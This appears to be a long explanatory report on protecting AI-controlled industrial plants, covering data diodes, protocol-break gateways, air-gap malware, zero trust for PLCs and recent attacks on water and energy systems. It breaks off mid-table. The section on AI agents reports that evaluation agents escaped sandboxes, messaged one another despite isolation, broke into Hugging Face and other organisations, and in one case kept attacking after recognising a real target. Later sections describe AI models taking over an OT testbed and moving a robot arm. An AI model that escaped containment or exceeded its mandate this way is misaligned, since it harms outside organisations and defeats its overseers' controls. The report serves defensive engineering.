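Plants need software updates, new AI models and sometimes setpoints from outside, but an outward-pointing diode blocks them all. An obvious solution is to add a second diode that points inward.

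Two diodes pointing in opposite directions recreate a two-way channel. A remote AI can read a tank's level through one, send a pump speed through the other and see the result in the next reading. An intruder who takes over the AI can do the same, and malicious software inside the plant can send reports out through one diode and receive instructions through the other. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which sells diodes, claims that pairs with unalterable controls on data types are as secure as any solution based on unidirectional gateways. Any such security has to come from those controls, because the two diodes together let data flow both ways.

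Using a separate one-way path for each direction still has some value. The security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, says that separate paths make it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to get information out. Engineers can also check each direction differently, and no replies can come in over the outward link. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, recommends that all connections start from inside, so that the plant has no open entrance for outsiders to find. But replies come back over these connections, so they can't replace a diode.

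A content-checking gateway inspects data on the inward path. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists its usual components as data diodes, equipment that ends the incoming network protocol, and filters that inspect the content. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, describes a similar arrangement, with separate import and export paths and a "protocol break" on the import path.

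In a protocol break, the gateway sends the plant a new message instead of the original, as the water-tank broker does. Suppose the permitted format has three fields: a tank number, a pump speed from 0 to 15 and a serial number. The gateway ends the outside connection, extracts the three values and checks that each is in range. It discards everything else, including headers and attachments, and writes a new message from the values. A malformed packet designed to crash the PLC and a program hidden in an unused field would both be stopped at the gateway.

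The format check limits what kind of data can enter, and it is more effective when the format is simple. A short list of numbers leaves little room for hidden content and needs only a small checking program, which engineers can inspect line by line. A complex document format needs a large program to read it, which may have its own flaws. An AI model is even harder to check, because the gateway can confirm that the file contains the expected quantity of numbers in the expected arrangement, but not how the model will behave. As with the broker, a correctly formatted pump speed can still overflow the tank. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), also from NCSC, warns against treating such a gateway as a single box that eliminates risk and asks owners to examine each flow of data.

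A small isolated site may not need an automatic gateway. Logiq, a British company that works on secure systems, says such a site may rely on tightly controlled removable media and a scanning station, a separate computer that examines each memory stick before it goes in. CISA recommends encrypting the data on removable media, verifying signatures before granting access, limiting who may use the media and auditing their use. Where feasible, it also suggests sandboxing, or opening a file in a confined environment to see what it does. None of these checks is nearly as certain as the missing fibre in a one-way link. A virus scanner can miss a new threat, and a valid signature shows only who signed a file, so a malicious file from an infiltrated supplier could still carry one.

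Owners can also limit how long a link exists. NCSC recommends "just-in-time" access, which enables a connection only when someone needs it. Software can do this, but a physical switch that disconnects the cable or cuts the modem's power is stronger. A local timer then disconnects the link if the technician forgets. The timer must not accept commands from the network it controls, or an intruder could keep the link connected.

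A link connected for 30 minutes a week is available 0.3% of the time, which greatly reduces its exposure to attackers who scan the internet for open systems. It protects much less against malware already on the supplier's computer, which can wait for the next session. During those 30 minutes the link is an ordinary two-way connection and needs the same checks as a permanent one. A remote AI that sends a new pump speed every five minutes would need the link almost constantly, so a timed switch is better suited to maintenance and model updates than to control.

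## What has gone wrong with isolated systems and with connected ones?

An air gap closes the network routes into a plant, so attackers have to find another way in. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, operatives brought it in on a USB device, in a campaign that many people believe US and Israeli teams led.

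The air gap made the attack harder because the attackers had to get a physical object into the site. It did not help once the program was inside, and any protection the centrifuges had did not save them. Local limits inside the air gap therefore defend against intruders as well as against a faulty AI.

### Malware built for air gaps

The security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of malicious programs designed to carry information across an air gap. It counted 17 over about 15 years, four of which emerged in the first half of 2020. All 17 were used for espionage, and at least one was also used for sabotage. They all attacked Windows computers and crossed the gap on USB drives.

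Most of these attackers worked remotely, taking over an ordinary connected computer and relying on staff to carry a memory stick between it and the isolated network. About half of the 17 sets of malware could only send information out. The rest could also receive commands, though usually only a few simple ones. Malware that can't receive commands has to carry all its instructions from the start. That may be enough to copy documents, but sabotaging a plant this way is harder because the attacker has to understand the equipment in advance.

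More than 75% of the sets used malicious shortcut or autorun files on the drives. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical Windows flaws involving shortcut files in the previous decade, but a patch protects an isolated computer only after someone carries it in, often on another memory stick. Researchers have shown that computers can leak data across an air gap through covert physical signals, but ESET found no confirmed attack that used them.

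ESET's count is a minimum because security companies find much new malware through reports that their products send over the internet, and isolated computers send none. Several of the 17 sets had been active for years before anyone exposed them. Sending security logs out through a data diode would make such malware easier to find.

The number of deliveries into a plant also affects its risk. If each delivery has an independent probability p of containing something harmful, the probability of at least one harmful delivery in n is

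1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A procedure that looks safe for one delivery may not be safe enough for thousands. Suppose each delivery a plant accepts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A plant that receives a new AI model every day for 20 years accepts 7,300 deliveries, and the probability that at least one is harmful is about 52%. With monthly deliveries, it is about 2.4%. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that deliveries are independent, although a supplier under an attacker's control could send many bad ones in a row.

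### Insiders and forgotten connections

In a few of ESET's cases, the attack involved no internet-connected computer. The evidence pointed to someone on site who prepared the drive, ran the program and took the stolen data away. An air gap does little against someone already inside. Limiting how much any one person can change alone helps, as does keeping records that the same person cannot erase.

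Other failures begin with a connection the owner has forgotten or never knew about. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, says in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* that many owners rely on a supposed air gap that "hasn't existed in the vast majority of environments for a long time". This is his judgement rather than a survey finding. He advises owners to find every link to the internet, the cloud and the office network, remove those the plant doesn't need and put a firewall on the rest.

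A network diagram shows only the connections that someone recorded, so owners have to inspect the site for modems, radios and contractors' lines, and test whether machines inside can reach an outside address. They should repeat the test after maintenance, because a technician may forget to remove a temporary connection.

### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were measuring how well their models could attack computers, so they had told the agents to hack and left out safeguards they apply to public versions. Both environments relied on software isolation rather than an air gap.

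OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, here an isolated virtual computer in the cloud, and used separate network controls to limit what the agent could reach. Agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service that stored ready-made programs. The service had its own internet access to download them.

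The isolation relied on the false assumptions that the package service would only supply packages and that agents in separate sandboxes could not communicate. Many of these agents shared the service and a single credential for it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The service also had previously unreported flaws, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox before relying on it.

The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

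Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts, so their account does not rest only on what the company told them. But they relied for much of the analysis on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself.

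Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of the behaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An AI controlling a plant can face an impossible task too. In the building tests with Trane, some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action. A controller that only chooses among pump speeds can do little in that situation, but an agent with general computer tools may look for a way around the limits.

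OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the test, but they decided it did not need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI did not link them to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

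OpenAI says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It reached that conclusion after studying the incident and improving its monitors. Its more useful lesson for a plant is not to assume that any single control is robust. OpenAI now wants network controls that still work if someone takes over a sandbox or a supporting service.

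A plant's update server or database is in much the same position as OpenAI's package service if both the office and the control network can reach it. The firewall may block every direct connection between the two networks and still leave a path through the shared machine. For each shared machine, the owner should ask what an intruder who took it over could reach.

An inward-pointing data diode would have fitted OpenAI's test better than a shared service with internet access. Staff could have sent approved packages in, and the agents could not have sent requests out over that link. This would have been less convenient, because someone would have had to choose the packages in advance. The agents could still have exchanged messages through any storage they shared inside.

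The isolation in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations was much weaker, because no barrier stood between the models and the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the problem to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that provided test environments. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the machines were connected, and neither company had checked carefully enough to notice.

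Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found it only in late July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

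The false statement about internet access probably made matters worse, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. One model continued even after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected this but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped once it saw the evidence. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It has an interest in that conclusion because it trained the models, but its account of the open connection supports it.

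Staff who believe that a plant is isolated may keep default passwords, delay updates and dismiss unusual traffic as a fault. If they are wrong, the plant has neither an air gap nor the protections that an openly connected plant would have.

These incidents are strong evidence that capable agents can get past software isolation that looked adequate. They don't show an AI crossing a physical gap. They are also a poor guide to how often an AI assigned to save energy would try to leave its environment, because these agents had instructions to attack computers.

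### Controllers open to the internet

Many connected systems have failed because their owners left PLCs directly reachable from the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), co-written with CISA and five other agencies, describes a campaign that had been disrupting PLCs since at least March 2026. The campaign affected water systems, energy companies and local government. The first version, published in April, focused on Rockwell Automation devices. By the July update, the agencies had also seen attempts on Schneider Electric and Siemens devices.

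The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to poorly configured PLCs, so they did not need to find a new flaw. They then changed or deleted parts of the control programs and altered the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without warning its operators. At one site, the altered program kept the ordinary control functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits.

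An intruder who can replace a PLC's program can also remove the limits written into it, and so could an AI agent that rewrites the program. At least one limit therefore has to sit in separate equipment.

The agencies' main advice is to disconnect PLCs from direct internet access and put them behind a secure gateway and a firewall. For Rockwell devices, they also recommend turning a physical switch on the controller to its "run" position. This protects the program from remote changes, but not the setpoints, which operators still have to change while the plant runs.

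The agencies report disruption across several sectors but say that only a few cases led to operational disruption and financial loss. A similar campaign that began in November 2023 had compromised at least 75 devices, so the danger of exposed PLCs was well known before 2026.

### Minnesota's water systems

Four days after the FBI updated its advisory, a coordinated attack began on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The state's IT agency said the attack took place on 26 and 27 July (Water Technology, *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*). Most confirmed cases involved equipment for monitoring and controlling water systems remotely, the agency said (The Bond Buyer).

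The town of Braham suffered one of the clearest physical effects. A water operator arrived on Monday morning to find that the treatment plant's pump had stopped (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Crews took the plant offline to investigate. The town's roughly 1,700 residents used water stored in a local tank, and the city asked them to use less. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, credit the water tower with limiting the damage.

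Other towns lost communications or automation but kept their services running. In Plymouth, cellular links failed at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and staff operated them manually, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack affected automated controls in South St. Paul and Maple Plain, and Maple Plain declared a local emergency. The state agency said public health remained protected.

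Stored water gave Braham time to respond, much as it would at the hypothetical tank, which takes four hours to fall to its low limit after the pump stops. This protection needs no network connection, so an intruder cannot turn it off by changing a password. But it works only if the tank is reasonably full when the attack begins. A remote AI that saves money by keeping less water in reserve would also leave less time to recover from an attack.

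Elsewhere the physical effects were worse. A joint alert from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency described loss of water pressure and flooding after attackers tampered with internet-connected PLCs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By early August, water and wastewater companies in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). US intelligence officials said Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack, but the agencies had not reached a definitive conclusion.

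None of these systems needed a strict air gap to avoid direct attack from the internet. A gateway that admitted only authorised staff would have blocked the most obvious route while letting a small utility monitor distant pumps. Remote monitoring matters in places like Braham, where a few people may have to look after equipment at several sites.

### Polish wind farms and a heating plant

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers entered the wind and solar farms' systems through internet-facing remote-access devices that required only a password. They then damaged control and communication equipment.

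The grid operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer supervise them remotely, but they kept producing electricity because their local equipment did not need a constant connection. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data, and the heat supply continued. The attack damaged equipment but did not cause a blackout.

The incident is a good argument for local fallback, but it tested fallback only partially. A grid may manage for a while without remote supervision of 30 small sites. It would have more difficulty if many more generators lost contact at once, or if the attackers had also stopped the generators from producing power.

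### Booz Allen's laboratory test

In October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen reported on a test in which AI models attacked an industrial network. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the isolated testbed in Virginia, which stood in for a factory. The testbed had hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a SCADA system, a motor drive, sensors and a robot arm. The engineers arranged them in layered zones, as in a working plant.

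The models received only the boundaries of the networks they were to explore, with no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. They achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. One run took just over 16 minutes from first breaching the perimeter to acting in the control zone. In the last test, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control and moved it. The rules required human approval before any physical action, so the test did not show how the models would behave without that check.

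Firewalls, segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in another run a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another method or route. They succeeded largely by using default passwords and the devices' ordinary protocols, so better basic security might have made their task considerably harder.

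A SCADA gateway was especially valuable to the models because it had live, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every PLC that the model had identified. Taking over the gateway gave access to all of them at once. A broker between a remote AI and a plant could create the same weakness if it held open connections to every controller and the controllers accepted whatever it sent.

Sixteen minutes gives people little time to stop an intrusion, but the physical process may allow more. Running the hypothetical tank's pumps at full speed for 16 minutes would raise the volume from 600 m³ to 640 m³, still 260 m³ below the high limit. An operator who noticed the rise could act, provided that the level sensor was still accurate. If an intruder opened a circuit breaker instead, operators would have no time to act before it took effect.

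A company's own testbed can show that an attack is possible against particular equipment, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere, because the company chooses the devices, passwords, defences and objectives. The 16-minute figure came from a single run, so it cannot be treated as typical. The test also started from a network that the models could reach, so it does not show whether an AI could cross an air gap.

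Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells defences against attacks by AI. Yet The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the company's earlier work also found a limit. The models performed almost perfectly against a flaw that testers had planted, but all nine scored zero against a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. An owner shouldn't rely on this limit, because other models have found new flaws under other conditions, as in the OpenAI incident.

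### Why physical damage is still rare

Attacks with physical effects remain uncommon. Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Waterfall sells products that isolate industrial networks, so it has little reason to play down the danger. But its count can include only attacks that someone recognised and reported, and operators may mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault.

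Part of the explanation may be that access to a plant isn't enough to damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery. The attacks that did damage differed from those that didn't mainly in how well the attacker understood the physical process.

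At a food producer in Israel, an intruder destroyed the compressors by misusing the refrigeration controls, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, never reached its harmful stage because of a logic error, and the function meant to change the treatment process was unfinished. Its only working component was the part that spread on USB drives, so its developers had made more progress on crossing an air gap than on controlling a water plant.

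The need to understand how a plant works is a weaker defence than a lock or a missing network connection, because attackers can acquire that knowledge. In its 2026 report, covered by TechTarget, the industrial security company Dragos said that several groups are mapping control loops inside the plants they enter and copying alarm data and configuration files. The groups may be preparing for attacks they have not yet attempted.

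AI could also supply some of the missing knowledge. An attacker who broke into the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, looking for data to steal, used Anthropic's Claude for much of the technical work. Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attempt to get through it failed because the utility had decent passwords, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind it. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model recognised without guidance that a protective relay was important for safety.

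Recognising a piece of equipment is easier than knowing how to make a whole process fail. A model's ability to move a robot arm does not show that the model can identify which movement would do lasting damage. The scarcity of process knowledge probably still protects many plants, but that protection may not last the 20 years that a PLC can stay in service.

A remote AI controller has to predict how the plant will respond to each command so that it can save energy or keep a tank within its limits. An intruder who took over the controller might therefore gain much of the process knowledge needed for an attack, along with the access. Owners should protect the trained model and its records of plant data as well as the link that carries its commands.

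### Why incident counts don't give failure rates

It would be useful to know whether isolated plants fail less often than connected ones, but a list of incidents cannot answer that question. If N plants of one kind each suffer f incidents a year on average, and a share d of those incidents becomes public, the expected public count is

C = N × f × d.

An analyst needs N and d as well as C to find f. Nobody has a reliable count of truly isolated plants, and incidents inside isolated networks are harder to detect.

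Suppose there are 100,000 plants, and that 54 of the 57 attacks in Waterfall's count hit connected plants and the other 3 hit isolated ones. The split and the number of plants are invented. The table shows how the same counts can support opposite conclusions.

| Assumption | Incidents per 10,000 connected plants | Incidents per 10,000 isolated plants |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 plants are isolated, and every incident becomes public | 6 | 3 |
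| Only 2,000 plants are isolated, and every incident becomes public | 5.5 | 15 |
| 10,000 plants are isolated, but only a third of their incidents become public | 6 | 9 |

Incidents are also hard to classify. If malware enters a supposedly air-gapped plant through a forgotten modem, one analyst may count it as a failure of isolation and another as an attack on a connected plant. The first approach measures how well isolation works in practice, including mistakes, while the second measures how well a perfect gap could work. An owner needs both measures and can't get either from a count that mixes the two approaches.

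Even with perfect records, the comparison would be unfair because isolated and connected systems attract different attackers. ESET attributes all 17 sets of air-gap malware to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, patient groups that often work for states. These groups target isolated networks because valuable systems tend to be there. Exposed water systems also face opportunists who try any device they can reach. A high failure rate at isolated sites might therefore reflect stronger attackers rather than weaker protection.

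A better study would compare similar plants that faced the same attackers, including plants that escaped harm. The Minnesota attack provides only the start of such a comparison. Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer that every system using either of two affected internet entrances "got hit". That suggests how exposed equipment fared in one campaign, but not how isolated systems would have fared against memory sticks or insiders.

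Incidents also come in clusters, as lost packets do on a data diode. The incidents at more than 30 water systems in Minnesota could be counted separately or as one campaign. In Anthropic's review, where the total is known, six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's test would have produced a handful of intruders at most, but about 700 joined the attack because others could follow once a few agents had found a way to communicate.

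## How does zero trust work in a control network?

In a control network, zero trust puts a checkpoint between whoever sends a command and the equipment that carries it out. A policy enforcement point on the path to the PLC allows or blocks each request. A policy decision point holds the rules and sends its decisions to the enforcement point.

Suppose the remote AI at the hypothetical water tank expects demand to rise at six in the morning. At ten past four the tank holds 600 m³ and the pumps run at speed 6, which supplies the 100 m³ an hour that the town uses. The AI asks for speed 9, which would pump in 150 m³ an hour, so the tank would gain 50 m³ an hour.

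### From the AI to the pump

The AI's computer connects to the enforcement point and presents a certificate, a digital document that ties a name to a cryptographic key. The computer proves that it holds the key by signing a random number the enforcement point has just generated, so an intruder cannot reuse an old signature. The enforcement point may also request attestation of the computer's software. At this stage the AI has only established its identity and does not yet have permission to change anything.

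The enforcement point then sends the decision point the details of the request, including the identity, the data point, the new value and the time. The decision point adds information from other sources. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones, including identity records, device health, threat reports and activity logs. A plant would add its own data, such as the tank's level and whether anyone is working on the pumps.

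If the request satisfies every rule, the decision point permits this one write. The enforcement point sends speed 9 to the PLC, which changes the speed of the pumps. Because a permitted write can still fail, the enforcement point then reads the speed back. It logs the request, the decision and the result. CISA wants such logs to leave the OT network by a path that nobody can use to get back in. A data diode is a good way to do this, and it would keep an intruder inside the plant from erasing the outside copy.

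### What the rules can test

CISA describes rules that permit reading or writing individual data points within a PLC, so an AI could be allowed to set the pump speed but not to change the alarms or the control program. The table shows a possible set of rules for the tank.

| Test | Example rule | The request for speed 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Data point | The AI may write only the pump speed | Passes |
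| Range | Speeds 0 to 12 | Passes |
| Rate of change | At most 3 steps every 5 minutes | Passes, as 6 to 9 is 3 steps |
| Time | One request per 5-minute slot, none during maintenance | Passes if nobody is working on the pumps |
| Plant state | Nothing above speed 6 if the tank holds over 800 m³ or the last reading is over a minute old | Passes at 600 m³ |
| Human approval | An operator confirms any speed above 9 | Not needed |

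The rate limit protects the pumps and pipes from sudden changes but does little to keep the tank below its high limit of 900 m³. At speed 12, the tank gains 100 m³ an hour, so it goes from 600 m³ to 900 m³ in three hours. The rate limit requires five minutes at speed 9 first, which delays this by two and a half minutes.

The plant-state rule alone does not guarantee that the tank won't overflow, because a policy can only refuse requests. If the AI sets speed 12 while the tank holds 600 m³ and then sends nothing more, the water passes 800 m³ without any request to block. Each accepted speed therefore needs an expiry time, after which the PLC returns to its own rule. The plant-state rule also depends on accurate readings from the level sensor.

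Human approval works only if operators have time to think about each request. The AI sends 288 requests a day, so if one in twenty needed approval, an operator would get about 14 a day from this tank alone.

### Why office methods need changing

Office zero trust usually assumes that devices can prove their identity, that central servers are reachable and that staff can install updates quickly. Often none of this is true in a control network. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. Some newer versions of industrial protocols provide them, but owners often leave them off to simplify integration or stay compatible with older devices. Even listing equipment carries some risk, because the scans that offices use to find computers can knock an old controller offline. CISA suggests identifying devices by observing existing traffic instead.

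Timing is another constraint. A control loop that repeats every 10 milliseconds can't wait for a check that takes 50. Owners can mostly avoid this problem by checking the setpoint and leaving the fast loop inside the PLC alone, since a request for a new setpoint that comes every five minutes can wait a second or two.

Where messages need protection, CISA generally prioritizes signing over encryption. A signature shows who sent a command and that nobody has altered it, but leaves the message readable. If a certificate expires, the receiver can still read a signed message, whereas an encrypted link might stop working. The owner has to decide in advance whether equipment should act on a message signed with an expired certificate, because accepting such messages also helps attackers.

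Many plants can install updates only during scheduled shutdowns. CISA discourages patching at other times unless the risk of attack is unusually high, though it wants more frequent updates for remote-access systems and devices at the network's edge. Changes to the zero-trust rules must also go through the plant's formal change procedure, with engineering, safety and operational reviews. Raising the AI's speed limit for the pumps from 12 to 13 would need a review much like the one for a change to the pumps themselves. The process is slow but sensible, because the rule helps determine what the pumps can do.

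A plant needs to keep identity records on site for emergency access. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, an identity-software company, says that single sign-on, where one central login opens many systems, has limits at plants that lose their outside connection. He recommends registering contractors locally in advance. CISA advises against connecting office and OT identity systems directly, since this gives attackers another way in. The AI should therefore have an identity that the plant itself issues and can revoke.

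### A gateway in front of an old PLC

An old PLC may carry out any correctly formatted command that reaches it, no matter who sent it. Owners can protect it with a gateway, a small computer with one port facing the wider network and another facing the PLC. The sender makes an authenticated, encrypted connection to the outer port. The gateway ends this connection and passes the command to the PLC in the old protocol, so the PLC needs no new software. CISA recommends this arrangement where secure protocols are unavailable.

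The protection depends on whether the gateway inspects the commands. A gateway that only wraps the old protocol in a secure tunnel can identify the sender, but it forwards whatever that sender transmits, including a new control program. If the gateway can parse the protocol, it can act as an enforcement point and allow only changes to the pump speed.

A gateway can also supply the PLC's password, so that a contractor or an AI never holds it. Help Net Security's *AppGate gives OT supervisors live monitoring and session termination controls* (2026) describes a product that does this for remote sessions. The product does not open a session it cannot record, and a supervisor decides whether to end a suspicious one. The description comes from the vendor, so it shows what such products are meant to do rather than how well they work.

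Behind the gateway, the old weakness remains. A technician's laptop, an infected neighbouring device or a forgotten modem on the inner side can still command the PLC without any check. If n devices share the segment behind one gateway, there are

n × (n − 1)

unchecked routes from one device to another. For 20 devices that makes 380. Dividing them into five groups of four, each with its own gateway, reduces the number to 60. A gateway for every device would leave none, but the owner would then have 20 gateways to buy, power and patch. It probably makes sense to reserve individual gateways for the devices that could do the most harm.

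The gateway is also a valuable target because an intruder who takes it over can send the PLC anything. The SCADA gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory was a similar target because it held open sessions with 14 devices.

Monitoring can reveal some of what a gateway cannot stop. Control traffic is regular, and CISA suggests raising an alarm when a system sends messages too often. If the PLC normally receives one command every five minutes and then receives two in that time, the extra one may come from an impostor, but the pumps may already have changed speed by the time the alarm is raised.

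Chin recommends first running a new gateway in monitoring-only mode, so that it logs what it would have blocked. The trial has to cover unusual conditions as well as normal ones. Rules based on data from a quiet spring season might block the right command during a large fire, when hydrants draw far more water than usual.

### When the policy server fails

The decision point usually runs on a server, which will sometimes be unavailable. Suppose the identity service, policy server, log server and network link each work 99.9% of the time, an invented figure, and fail independently. All four then work at once 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴), which leaves about 35 hours a year when the enforcement point cannot complete its checks. Operators should expect such failures in a plant that runs for 20 years.

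Blocking everything during those hours can endanger the process. If the pumps are at speed 12 and the block also covers the operators' screens, nobody can slow the pumps from the control room, and the tank reaches its high limit within three hours. Allowing everything would let an intruder bypass every rule by crashing the policy server.

In a better design, the enforcement point refuses new commands from outside the plant when it loses contact with the policy server, but local control continues. The PLC returns to its own rule for starting and stopping the pumps, and operators keep control through accounts stored on site. Readings continue to leave the plant. The owner loses the AI's energy savings for a few hours, but the plant keeps supplying water. This agrees with CISA's advice to make each zone self-sufficient, with as little reliance on outside networks as possible.

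For this design to work, the PLC must have a timer that starts the local rule when commands stop arriving. Without one, it may hold the last speed. The operators' path to the PLC must not depend on the same policy server. When the server returns, the enforcement point should discard any queued requests, because a speed chosen at four o'clock may be wrong at six. The AI then has to read the current level before it sends a new command.

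Short-lived permissions can let permitted commands continue when the policy server is briefly unreachable. The server signs a permission that lasts, for example, ten minutes, and the enforcement point can verify the signature without contacting the server. But the permission keeps working until it expires, even if the owner has withdrawn it. How long it may last depends on the physical process. Ten minutes at speed 12 would add about 17 m³ to the tank, which is harmless at 600 m³, but even one second may be too long for a circuit breaker.

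A backup policy server protects against hardware faults. If two servers are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. But an expired certificate or a faulty rule can stop both at once, so the plant still needs its local fallback.

### American guidance and international standards

CISA published its non-binding guide to zero trust in OT in April 2026 with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. The guide warns buyers about systems that "assume security through air-gapping or segmented architecture alone", because attackers could exploit a false sense of isolation. It still calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT and recommends data diodes. A buyer could ask the supplier what a PLC would do with a command from an intruder who had already reached its network.

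A July 2025 directive requires the American military to have at least "target level" zero trust on all its systems, including control systems, according to the Department of War. In November 2025 the department listed 105 zero-trust activities for OT, 84 at target level and 21 at a more advanced level. Counting completed activities is an easy way to track progress but a weak measure of security, because a single unfinished activity may leave open the route that an attacker uses.

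The National Security Agency (NSA) followed in October 2026 with guidance mainly for defence networks and their suppliers, but its announcement set no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

Civilian agencies appear to be much less advanced. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports an industry coalition's complaint that no directive sets minimum OT practices for them. An agency also has to know which devices it has before it can write access rules for them, but the article cites a government audit in which only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met a requirement to list their connected devices, two years after the deadline.

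These efforts build on IEC 62443, an older international series of standards for industrial security. It divides a plant into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the communication paths between zones). At the tank, the PLC, pumps and level sensor could form one zone and the safety instrumented system another. The link to the AI would be a conduit, with the enforcement point on it. Under zero trust, the AI would need authorization each time it used the conduit, and a device could not command its neighbours just because it shared their zone. The second requirement is hard to meet with old PLCs because a gateway does not check the routes behind it.

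Newer PLCs may depend less on a gateway. ISA 62443-4-2, one part of the series, sets security levels for individual components, and the NSA has published six further requirements for controllers in national security systems. According to the International Society of Automation's *ISASecure to Develop Certification Scheme for Commercial Components Procured by US Government* (2026), the society's certification body is working with the NSA on a scheme for such components. The scheme was still in development in August 2026.

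NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision released on 21 September, adds architecture guidelines on applying zero trust and protecting system management functions. The policy server, for example, needs protection because anyone who can change its rules can permit any command. The draft also covers more sectors, including water and freight rail, and discusses how industrial devices are converging with the cloud. NIST set a comment deadline of 30 November 2026, so the final text may differ.

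### Letting AI agents make access decisions

Writing and maintaining rules takes work, and Roy and colleagues propose letting AI agents decide instead. In their system, a coordinating agent receives each request and consults specialist agents, all of which use the same language model. The agents for identity, certificates and threats can each refuse a request outright. If none of them does, the coordinator consults others, such as the agent for device health. Each agent i gives a trust score sᵢ and a confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1, and the system calculates the weighted average

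T = Σcᵢsᵢ / Σcᵢ.

It allows the request if T reaches a threshold, which is 0.85 for a classified network in one example.

Averaging can hide a serious warning. In that example, a drone requests permission to write data, and four agents each give a score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95. Suppose the device-health agent had instead found altered software and given a score of 0 with a confidence of 0.40. T would be 2.60 / 3.00, or 0.87, and the system would still allow the write. At a plant, a failed health check should block the command whatever the other scores are.

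The testbed simulated a military coalition with five network zones and contained no industrial plant. The agents received 160 synthetic requests, half of them legitimate. They decided 95.0% of them correctly, allowing 3 of the 80 illegitimate requests and refusing 5 of the 80 legitimate ones. The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests.

| Bad requests among 10,000 | Bad requests allowed | Good requests refused |
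|---|---|---|
| 5,000, the same share as in the test | About 190 | About 310 |
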